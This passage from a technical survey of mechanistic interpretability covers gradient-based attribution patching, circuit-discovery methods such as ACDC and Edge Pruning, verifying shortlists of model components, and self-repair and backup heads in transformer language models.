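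GIM scored an average of 2.13 on one of the measures in MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. But Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the Mary and John task in Llama 3.1 8B, GIM's error was 30.6%, compared with 19.8% for plain attribution patching. These results don't really conflict, because MIB tests whether a set of connections works together, while Zhang and Wang tested how well each score matches the effect of patching one head alone, which GIM isn't designed to estimate. A researcher who plans to check a shortlist by patching components one at a time should probably prefer a method that predicts the effect of each patch, and use GIM as a second ranking to look for components that duplicate one another.

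### Which units suit the estimates

Gradient estimates are most accurate for small units. Patching one neuron or head changes the residual stream only slightly, so the rest of the model responds almost linearly. Patching a whole layer changes the residual stream much more, so the linear estimate is less accurate. The median errors that Zhang and Wang measured for plain attribution patching mostly follow this pattern.

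| Unit | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | not reported |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| Full residual stream at one layer | 45.4% | 42.1% |

The two rows for neurons show that it is better to estimate a neuron's effect after its activation function than before it. Patching at either point has exactly the same effect on the model, but the estimate is about eight times as accurate after the function, because it no longer relies on a gradient approximation of that function. Kramár and colleagues chose the later point for this reason. The second-order correction therefore did little there, reducing the error by only 7% in Pythia-410M, compared with 67% before the activation function.

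The method also seems to work well for learned features. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found correlations of at least 0.9996 between attribution patching and exact effects. By contrast, the median error for whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 45.6%. There are few whole layers to test, so exact patching is usually the better choice for them, unless the prompt is so long that testing each layer at each token takes a lot of compute.

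The low medians for heads are somewhat reassuring, but they cover all heads, most of which have small effects. For the five most important heads, the errors in the earlier table were 18% to 53% of the full range of effects. A shortlist should therefore include more components than the researcher expects to find, and the top scorers should be confirmed with exact patching. Kramár and colleagues compared methods for finding the components with the largest effects in models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching was the most efficient, apart from their own improved versions of it. It was only somewhat less effective when they paired two unrelated passages, so it doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

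Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied the basic estimate to every MLP neuron in six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used the logit difference on matched pairs of problems from 46 tasks. They then replaced the outputs of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with their contrast values and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks of the same broad kind and by 2.5% on the rest. The highest-scoring neurons did affect behaviour at this scale, but the experiment didn't measure how many important neurons were outside the top 0.1%.

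## Drawing up the shortlist and checking it

A ranking doesn't determine how many components to inspect, so the researcher needs a rule for where the shortlist ends. The researcher then needs to check that the listed components matter and that the unlisted ones don't, and the second check is much harder.

### Cutting off a ranking

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number or percentage of the highest-scoring components, as Han and colleagues did with the top 0.1% of neurons. This sets the amount of work in advance, but the observations of Tufanov and colleagues make it doubtful that the same shortlist length suits every prompt.

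A score threshold lets the length of the shortlist vary. It works best when the score has a meaningful unit, for example when the researcher keeps every head that moves the logit difference by at least 0.1. The threshold doesn't carry over to another metric or replacement value, because changing either one changes the scale of the scores.

The researcher can also keep the smallest list that accounts for a chosen share $\rho$ of the summed effect. With scores sorted from largest to smallest, this is the smallest $k$ for which

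$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i} \ge \rho .$$

Lieberum and colleagues used this rule to select the 45 heads and MLP layers in Chinchilla 70B, with $\rho$ = 0.8 and positive direct contributions as the scores. Suppose six components score 4, 3, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total is 10, so the top three make up 80%. The rule assumes that the sum of the scores is meaningful, which is true of direct contributions with the scale factor held fixed but not of patching effects in general. Many small scores can also make the list much longer. If the model has another 10,000 neurons that score 0.001 each, the total rises to 20, and the 80% list grows from three components to 6,006.

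All three rules judge each component by its own score, so the listed components may not work as a set. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of random words, later sees the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They kept the connections that scored highest under EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path, and gave all others their values from contrast prompts. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, the kept connections recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy. The same number of connections chosen by a greedy search recovered 79% to 99%. They explain that independent ranking can select connections that don't form a path from input to output. The gap may be partly specific to this task, since EAP-IG had the best average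 result in the original MIB benchmark.

### Greedy removal

The greedy search in that comparison was ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC has no separate scoring stage. It starts with every connection in the model and removes what it can:

1. Start at the output and work back toward the input, one component at a time.
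2. For each connection into the current component, replace what the connection carries with its value on the contrast prompt. Keep all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure how far the predictions now lie from the full model's. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.

If $H$ is the set of connections still in place, the test for removing connection $e$ is

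$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M \,\|\, H \setminus e\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M \,\|\, H\big) < \tau .$$

A component stays on the shortlist if at least one of its connections survives.

ACDC runs each test with the earlier removals in place, so it can keep a component that single patching would miss. If two heads do the same job, removing the first doesn't affect the behaviour, but removing the second then destroys it, so ACDC keeps the second. The order of the tests determines which head it keeps. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

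On the year-completion task described earlier, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the known mechanism. On the Mary and John task, with the logit difference as the criterion, ACDC missed the heads that push toward the wrong name. Removing such a head improves the metric, so ACDC always removes it. With KL divergence as the criterion, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

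The choice of $\tau$ strongly affects the length of the list. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> on five Pythia models. They discarded any value if another gave both a smaller set of connections and predictions closer to the full model's, then picked one of the rest. Moving one step up or down from the chosen value changed the number of connections by a factor of two to three. They also tested connections found with words of one frequency on words of another, and the same step changed how well those connections worked by at most 5.5 percentage points. The length of an ACDC list is therefore a poor measure of the size of the mechanism.

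Which connections make the list is also partly arbitrary. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with fresh words of the same frequency, they got different connections that did the same job. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Their whole procedure took about 736 GPU-hours on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

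ACDC tests every connection separately. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues report that it took 18,783 seconds on GPT-2 small with 200 examples, or about 0.6 seconds per connection. They count 3.87 million connections in CodeLlama-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model for programming. Testing these would take about 26 days even if the larger model ran as fast as GPT-2 small.

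### Learning the list by gradient descent

Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues propose, optimizes the whole list at once. Every connection from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ receives the input

$$\sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the contrast prompt. A value of 1 leaves the connection intact and a value of 0 patches it. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimize

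$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the share of connections removed so far and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also adapt, to keep pushing $s$ toward $t$.

After training, Bhaskar and colleagues convert the masks into a list of connections to keep. They use the average mask value as the share to keep, then search for the cut-off that gives that share. The cut-off usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher can choose another cut-off to get a list of a given length. The method assumes that rounding the masks to 0 or 1 does little harm, but a connection with a mask of 0.5 carried a blend of two prompts before rounding, which the final list can't reproduce.

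Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates. Each method kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's connections and ran on one H100 GPU. The divergence measures how far the predictions made using only those connections are from the full model's, so lower is better.

| Method | Time, 200 examples | Divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | Divergence |
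|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | not run | not run |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning's list did better than chance. Edge Pruning uses a fixed number of training steps, so its running time hardly grows with the number of examples. The three methods' results were much closer on tasks with a single template or very few possible answers.

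The method also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True" given either an instruction or three worked examples. With the instruction, 1,041 connections gave an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples, 1,464 connections gave 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The two lists shared 653 connections. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours. Bhaskar and colleagues then interpreted only a small region of the result by hand, because even a list this short is hard to work through.

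The method needs a lot of memory because it stores every component's output separately instead of adding them into one stream. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running a fast approximate method first, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines attribution scores with edge pruning. Learned lists also vary with the random starting point. Across 12 starting points on GPT-2 small, the lists were about equally faithful to the full model, but any two typically shared only about 50% to 70% of the connections that appeared in either.

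### Verification from the top down

Ranking components and then checking them exactly is usually enough for a researcher who wants individual components to inspect. Kramár and colleagues, who call the checks verification, sort all nodes by the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate. They then patch each node in that order to measure its true effect, until the budget runs out. Suppose the estimates and true effects of four nodes are as follows.

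| Node | Estimated effect | Estimated rank | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| D | 0.01 | 900 | 1.5 |

After 20 exact runs, the researcher knows that B was a false positive and can drop it, having wasted one run. D is a false negative, which the 20 runs don't reveal. Continuing down the list would reveal it only at rank 900.

Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes a method needs before it has measured all of the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects:

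$$C(K) = C_{\text{estimate}} + \max_{n \,\in\, \text{true top } K} \mathrm{rank}(n).$$

The first term is the compute needed to produce the ranking. In the example, the true top three are A, D and C, so verification takes 900 runs, while a perfect ranking would take 3. Because one badly ranked node can determine how many runs are needed, Kramár and colleagues also report the compute needed to find 90% of the top nodes.

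To compare methods with a single number, they divide each cost by $K$, the cost under a perfect ranking, and take a weighted geometric mean:

$$\exp\left( \frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}} \right).$$

The weights $1/K$ give the top 10 nodes about as much influence as the next 90. A perfect method scores 1.

Computing this cost requires the true effect of every node, which is why their comparison stopped at Pythia-12B, a model small enough to patch exhaustively. The baselines were four ways to search without gradients:

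- The iterative method patches nodes in random order. With many prompts, it tries each node on a few of them and fully measures the most promising ones.
- Subsampling patches large random subsets and infers each node's effect from the results.
- Blocks patches fixed groups of nodes, then opens the groups with the largest effects.
- The hierarchical method does the same with groups inside groups.

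If only one of Chinchilla 70B's 2.7 billion neuron nodes had any effect, the hierarchical method could find it in about 60 runs by repeatedly splitting groups of nodes into three. But real models have many nodes with positive and negative effects, which can cancel out within a group.

Plain attribution patching clearly beat all four baselines, and AtP\* found the last few important nodes with less compute than plain attribution patching. When Kramár and colleagues required only 90% recall on Pythia-12B, the remaining misses were a small minority. AtP\* can look worse than simpler versions on the single-number summary because its extra backward passes add a fixed amount of compute even when there are no more false negatives to find.

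On the Mary and John task, AtP\* ranked nodes notably worse when the true effects were measured by denoising, which means restoring clean outputs in the contrast run. The AtP\* paper has no satisfactory explanation for this, so anyone who verifies a shortlist by denoising may see the same problem. The paper also cautions that models much larger than Pythia-12B, or built differently, may behave differently.

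### Putting a bound on what the shortlist missed

Testing each unlisted node individually would defeat the purpose of the filter. Kramár and colleagues instead test many at once and use statistics to limit how large a missed effect could be:

1. Set aside the top $K$ nodes by AtP\* score. In their tests, $K$ was 1,024.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest, including each node with a small probability $p$, such as 0.01 or 0.03.
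3. Pick a random prompt pair, patch the whole subset in one run, and record the effect on the metric.
4. Repeat with new subsets.
5. For each node, average the effects of the runs that patched it and of the runs that didn't. The difference estimates the node's own effect.
6. Find the smallest effect size $\theta$ that the data rule out for every unlisted node.

Step 6 uses a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ. For node $n$, let $\bar{\imath}^{+}$ and $\bar{\imath}^{-}$ be the average effects with and without the node, $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ their standard deviations, and $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ the numbers of runs. The test statistic is

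$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\bar{\imath}^{+} - \bar{\imath}^{-}|}{\sqrt{(s^{+})^2/m^{+} + (s^{-})^2/m^{-}}}.$$

A large value means that a true effect of $\theta$ would be very unlikely to produce a difference this small. Suppose a node appears in about 30 of 1,000 random subsets drawn with $p$ = 0.03. The average effect is 0.25 in those runs and 0.20 in the other 970, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The node's estimated effect is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.019. At 99% confidence, the test rules out any effect above 0.096. With four times as many runs and the same averages, the limit falls to about 0.07.

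The bound for the whole unlisted group is the largest of these individual limits, and it needs no correction for testing many nodes. If a missed node's true effect is $\theta$ or more, the researcher can wrongly rule it out only if that node's own test fails, which happens at most 1% of the time.

Every run contributes to the estimate for every node, so the number of runs needn't grow in proportion to the number of nodes. More nodes still make the bound looser, because one of them is likely to have an unusually large difference by chance. Among a million nodes with no effect, the largest chance difference would typically be about five standard errors. The 99% bound would then be about seven standard errors, and only more runs would lower it.

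In a test on Pythia-12B with a single prompt pair, the procedure found the largest false negative fairly early. In another test, over many prompt pairs, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept tightening with more runs. In that second test, the check also took much less compute than verification, because each random subset needs only one prompt pair, while verification has to patch every listed node on every pair.

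The procedure assumes additivity, meaning that patching a set of nodes has about the same effect as the sum of patching each one alone. If pairs of nodes interact, with $\sigma_{nn'}$ as the extra effect of patching $n$ and $n'$ together, Kramár and colleagues show that the expected estimate is

$$I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'} .$$

If a node's interactions add up to −5 and $p$ is 0.01, the estimate is 0.05 too low. A smaller $p$ reduces this bias, but each node then appears in fewer subsets, so the researcher needs more runs. The t-test also assumes that the effects are roughly normally distributed, which seemed true when Kramár and colleagues inspected them.

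Even a valid bound covers only the effect of patching a node alone. If a component has a working backup, patching it alone may have almost no effect, so the shortlist could omit it and still correctly pass the check.

### Correcting the estimates that nobody checks

Verification improves only the estimates it replaces. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that in about half of the layers and prompts they examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the neurons had estimation errors of the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, estimates this shared error from a small sample and subtracts it from the remaining estimates.

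For one prompt and one layer, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Draw eight neurons at random from each group and patch these 64 exactly.
4. Take the median of the 64 errors, where each error is the exact effect minus the estimate.
5. Spend the remaining 192 measurements on the largest estimates outside the sample.
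6. Use the exact effect for every measured neuron, and the estimate plus the median error for every other one.

The median is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.096, which would be too large a correction for almost every neuron. With 64 sampled neurons on a subject-verb agreement task, correcting with the median reduced the error by 19%, compared with 10% for the mean.

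The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried using the median error of the top-ranked neurons instead, which would have made the sample unnecessary. The results were worse than with plain verification in eight of nine settings, and the error nearly doubled on the Mary and John task in Gemma-2-9B.

The comparison covered all neurons in three layers of each model. Plain top-down verification ran for as long as Guided-AP took with 256 measurements per layer. The figures show how much lower Guided-AP's average error was.

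| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 17.4% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| Factual recall | 26.2% | 12.3% | 17.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 19.9% | 10.9% | 13.7% |

In Qwen3-32B, the 256 measurements covered 1% of a layer's 25,600 neurons. The results for that model come from only 10 to 40 prompts per task. The gains shrank to between 8% and 14% when Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against reference effects computed with higher numerical precision in the final step.

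Guided-AP also compared well with the second-order correction from Zhang and Wang's earlier paper. On 30 Mary and John prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the total error as a share of the total effect was 1.47% for plain attribution patching, 1.32% with a one-step correction of 256 neurons and 0.95% with Guided-AP. The one-step correction took 18.7 seconds per layer and Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds. A four-step correction took 132 seconds, longer than the 125 seconds needed to patch all 14,336 neurons exactly.

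The correction seems to help little with drawing up a shortlist, however. It adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it can't change the signed order of those neurons. It can change their order by absolute size, but a neuron whose estimate is near zero because of an unusual error stays near zero. Both Guided-AP and plain verification already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B. The correction is more useful to someone who needs accurate effect sizes for the whole layer.

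### Learning from earlier prompts

A component's error is often similar across prompts, so a second version of Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they spread 1,600 exact measurements over 50 calibration prompts, then corrected the estimate of each head's average effect over 100 new prompts without taking any measurements on the new prompts.

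On factual recall, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. On the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the heads were measured for calibration on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and their errors there may not be typical of their errors on other prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Measuring each head on a random selection of prompts should reduce this risk, although more measurements would then go to heads with small effects.

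The same idea can guide which heads to verify on each new prompt, by choosing those with the largest expected error instead of the largest estimate. The benefit of this learned choice outweighed the set-up work only in long analyses. For projected analyses of 1,000 prompts, plain verification was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and the learned choice was never significantly better.

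Lower error didn't reliably help find the most important heads either. In one setting, a variant that learned from estimates of curvature reduced the average error by 11%, but the share of the ten largest effects it found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. This is probably because heads with unreliable estimates aren't necessarily important, and measuring them leaves fewer measurements for the heads that are. When the goal is a shortlist, it is usually better to verify the largest estimates first.

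### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons in Gemma-2-9B that matter most, on average, across 100 prompt pairs from the Mary and John task. The model has 42 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 602,112 in total, and the researcher counts each neuron once per prompt rather than once per token. Based on Zhang and colleagues' timings on one L40S GPU, attribution patching would take about 0.27 seconds per layer, and each exact measurement would take about 6.7 milliseconds. The budget below assumes that the three layers they timed are typical and that patching a random subset takes as long as patching one neuron.

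| Step | Patched runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate all neurons on 100 pairs | none | 19 minutes |
| Patch the top 1,000 exactly on 100 pairs | 100,000 | 11 minutes |
| Patch random subsets of the other neurons | 500,000 | 56 minutes |
| Total | 600,000 | about 1.4 hours |
| For comparison: patch every neuron exactly on 100 pairs | 60 million | 4.6 days |

The estimate for the first step is generous, because one backward pass can cover all layers.

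With $p$ = 0.01, each unlisted neuron appears in about 5,000 of the random subsets. If the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points of logit difference, the standard error for each neuron is about 0.004, and the 99% bound is about 0.03 even if none of the unlisted neurons matters. With 20,000 subsets, this step would take about two minutes, but the bound would be about 0.15, which could easily exceed the effects of many neurons on the list.

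If the researcher also needs accurate effect sizes for all 602,112 neurons on every prompt, Guided-AP takes about 2.4 hours to reduce the error to 0.94%, while plain verification takes about 19 hours to reduce it to 1%.

All of these steps take little time compared with interpretation. At five minutes per neuron, inspecting the full list of 1,000 would take 83 hours. The researcher can start with the 100 neurons that had the largest exact effects in the second step, which would take a little over eight hours.

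## Components that matter but score low

With unlimited compute, a researcher could patch every component instead of estimating its effect. This would remove the misses caused by gradient error and the need for a statistical bound on missed effects. Some components that matter would still score near zero, because changing one component at a time can have a small average effect over one set of prompts even when that component contributes a lot to the model's computation.

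### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose heads A and B each carry a signal on the clean prompt and lose it on the contrast prompt. If either signal is enough, the logit difference is 3 whenever at least one head carries its signal. If both are required, the difference is 3 only when both heads carry their signals.

| Heads that carry the signal | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
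| A and B (clean run) | 3 | 3 |
| B only (A noised in the clean run) | 3 | 0 |
| A only (A denoised in the contrast run) | 3 | 0 |
| Neither (contrast run) | 0 | 0 |

Patching two heads one at a time can miss both of them. Noising misses them when either head is enough for the task, while denoising misses them when the model needs both. Patching in both directions and keeping every component that scores high in at least one finds the heads in both cases, but takes twice as many runs.

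This check fails when the two patterns are nested. Suppose the model needs a third head, C, as well as at least one of A and B. Noising A does nothing because B still has the signal, and denoising A does nothing because C is still missing. The same is true of B, so both heads score zero in both directions, and comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the problem. Noising does find C. If the researcher then restores C in the contrast run, restoring A as well raises the logit difference from 0 to 3. Components that score zero may therefore need a second test after the researcher has changed the ones already on the shortlist.

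According to Kadem and Zheng, the problem arises because common tests of importance assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present. When this assumption is false, a component's importance depends on which other components are present.

### Backup heads

The best-known example is the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. These heads normally do little to move "Mary" into the output, but they take over when the name movers, which usually do this, are removed. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this on its own set of prompts, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

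The name movers can therefore score too low because other heads make up for their loss, and the backups can because they do little while the name movers work. Better measurement of the intact model can't fully solve this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so any score that uses only these quantities must rank the two equally.

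Its remedy is to remove a known set of components $S$ and look for others whose effect grows:

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{u}\big).$$

Here $z_0$ is the intact model's logits, the other subscripts list the components removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change, with more weight on likely next words. If removing a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.8 after the name movers are removed, its growth is 0.7. A head whose removal has the same effect in both cases has zero growth.

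Removing the name movers left 141 heads, and the test was to rank the eight backups above the other 133. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Remove each head alone | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing three other heads with a similar overall effect | 0.40 |

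The last row shows that the researcher has to remove the right heads, so this check can only extend a shortlist that is already good. It takes two runs per candidate and prompt, or about 10,000 runs per prompt for all the heads in Chinchilla 70B, which is far fewer than testing the heads in pairs. A version that compares gradient estimates in the two states scored 0.938, which makes the check practical for large models. The evidence outside this task is weaker. Across 12 tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, growth agreed with direct measurements of compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

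### Self-repair beyond one task

Self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one, isn't limited to GPT-2 small or to names. It explains why McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer in Chinchilla had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution changed.

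When an attention layer was removed in their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer's logit, and MLP layers that had been lowering that logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the total effect of removing an attention layer was less than a third of its direct contribution. The later response tracked the lost contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the two shared 92% of their variance. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

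Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, using up to a million tokens per model, and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but this effect showed no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

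Part of the repair happens without any other component responding. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, so the model divides the stream by a smaller scale factor and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right word's logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If removing the head lowers the scale factor by about 2%, the logit drops by only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. A researcher can check for this by repeating the patch with the scale factor held at its original value. Zero ablation changes the size of the stream most, so avoiding it also helps.

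Individual neurons account for some of the rest. When one head was removed from Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been lowering the correct word's logit, and they lowered it less after the head was removed.

Rushing and Nanda also report that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes move names on other text while the name movers are intact. These heads are backups only relative to the Mary and John task, so scoring heads on a wider range of text may reveal some of them without removing anything.

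### Components that switch on, or that always push back

The word "backup" suggests that a component detects a failure and switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what researchers call self-repair is a steady opposition that is already there before any removal. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgement that a statement was true or false. They then changed the strength of that signal gradually. A strength $\lambda$ of 1 is normal, 0 removes the information, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement. For a later component $r$, they fitted

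$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the component's contribution to the right verdict. A component that switches on should stay flat and then jump, while one that always pushes back should follow a straight line with a negative slope.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. By the formula, a component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes nothing in the normal run and 1 point when the earlier signal is gone, so even an exact score can miss it.

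Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues think it has one, but their main evidence comes from one task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed a linear trend, all with negative slopes.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also supports steady opposition as part of the explanation. It compared the outputs of neighbouring layers with nothing removed from the model. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Changing the strength of one layer's output caused the next layer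 to adjust its correction. Removing the earlier output should therefore also remove part of the correction, which makes the measured effect smaller. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two kinds of response. After the removal of ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Components other than the known suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of this, so reduced suppression by those heads doesn't account for all of the recovery. The model also compensated when the heads' weights were stored at low precision instead of the heads being removed, which suggests that self-repair isn't just an artefact of ablation.

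### Is the effect of removal the right measure?

McGrath and colleagues describe two tiny models in which exact ablation gives an early component a score of zero, because removing it doesn't change the output. In the first model, a later component always subtracts whatever the early one wrote, so the output is zero either way and the early component contributes nothing overall. In the second, the early component supplies the whole answer, and a later component writes the same answer only if the early one fails.

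Zero is the right score in both models for predicting the effect of pruning or editing the component. The case against using that score as a filter is that interpretability usually aims to explain how the intact model reached its answer. In the model with a backup, the early component alone produced the answer, so an explanation based on a shortlist that omits it would describe a computation that never took place. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acted or with those that would have compensated. They suggest borrowing from theories of actual causation, which deal with causes whose effects would have happened anyway.

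Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair when the goal is only to decide which components to inspect. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so they may still stand out after a large percentage reduction. If a head has a direct effect of 2 and the model repairs 70% of its loss, the remaining 0.6 still exceeds the effects of most heads. With the same repair, a head that starts at 0.1 falls to 0.03 and may drop off the list. They add that repair can be complete on some narrow tasks, and that differences in repair between heads can change the order near the cut-off. McGrath and colleagues raise the more serious concern that important components may be especially likely to have backups. If so, scores would fall most for the components that are most important to find.

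It seems best to compute both measures and inspect any component with a large direct effect and a small total effect. The direct scores of later components help distinguish the two explanations. A later component that cancels the early one already has a large negative score in the intact run, while a dormant backup has a score near zero. This check covers only components that write to the output directly. Testing those that work through others, such as the heads that detect the repeated name, requires removing several components together.

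### What the contrast prompts have in common

A component that writes the same vector on both prompts has a patching effect of exactly zero, even if the answer depends on it. Something close to this can easily happen, as in the year-completion task, where the comparison heads still mattered when the start year ended in 01, though less when it ended in 00.

Patching from 01 thus replaces one working comparison with another. It can detect components that carry the particular year, but it will understate the importance of any component that signals only that the end year must be later. Those components' effects can't have cancelled completely, since the original researchers found the comparison heads by patching with 01.

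Replacing a component's output with an average can also hide its importance, because the average keeps any information the inputs share. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with a mean, but every Mary and John sentence repeats a name. A mean over those sentences would still carry the fact that some name occurs twice, which helps the model solve the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also took a separate mean for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information, since the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. As a result, this test cannot detect a component that only tracks the grammar.

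A researcher can look for components that don't show up under one contrast by adding another that changes something different, such as 00 in place of 01. They can also compare patching with mean ablation over a much broader set of text, looking for components that have a large effect when ablated but almost none when patched.

### Components that matter on a few prompts

If a component has an effect of size $a$ on a fraction $q$ of prompts and none on the rest, its mean effect is $qa$. A head that moves the logit difference by 2 points on 2% of prompts has a mean effect of 0.04, so it ranks below a head that moves it by 0.05 on every prompt. Taking absolute values before averaging, as AtP\* does, doesn't change this ranking.

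A component can also score low because the sample contains no prompt on which it matters. With 128 prompts, the chance of this is $0.98^{128}$, or about 8%, for a component that matters on 2% of prompts, and 77% for a component that matters on 0.2%.

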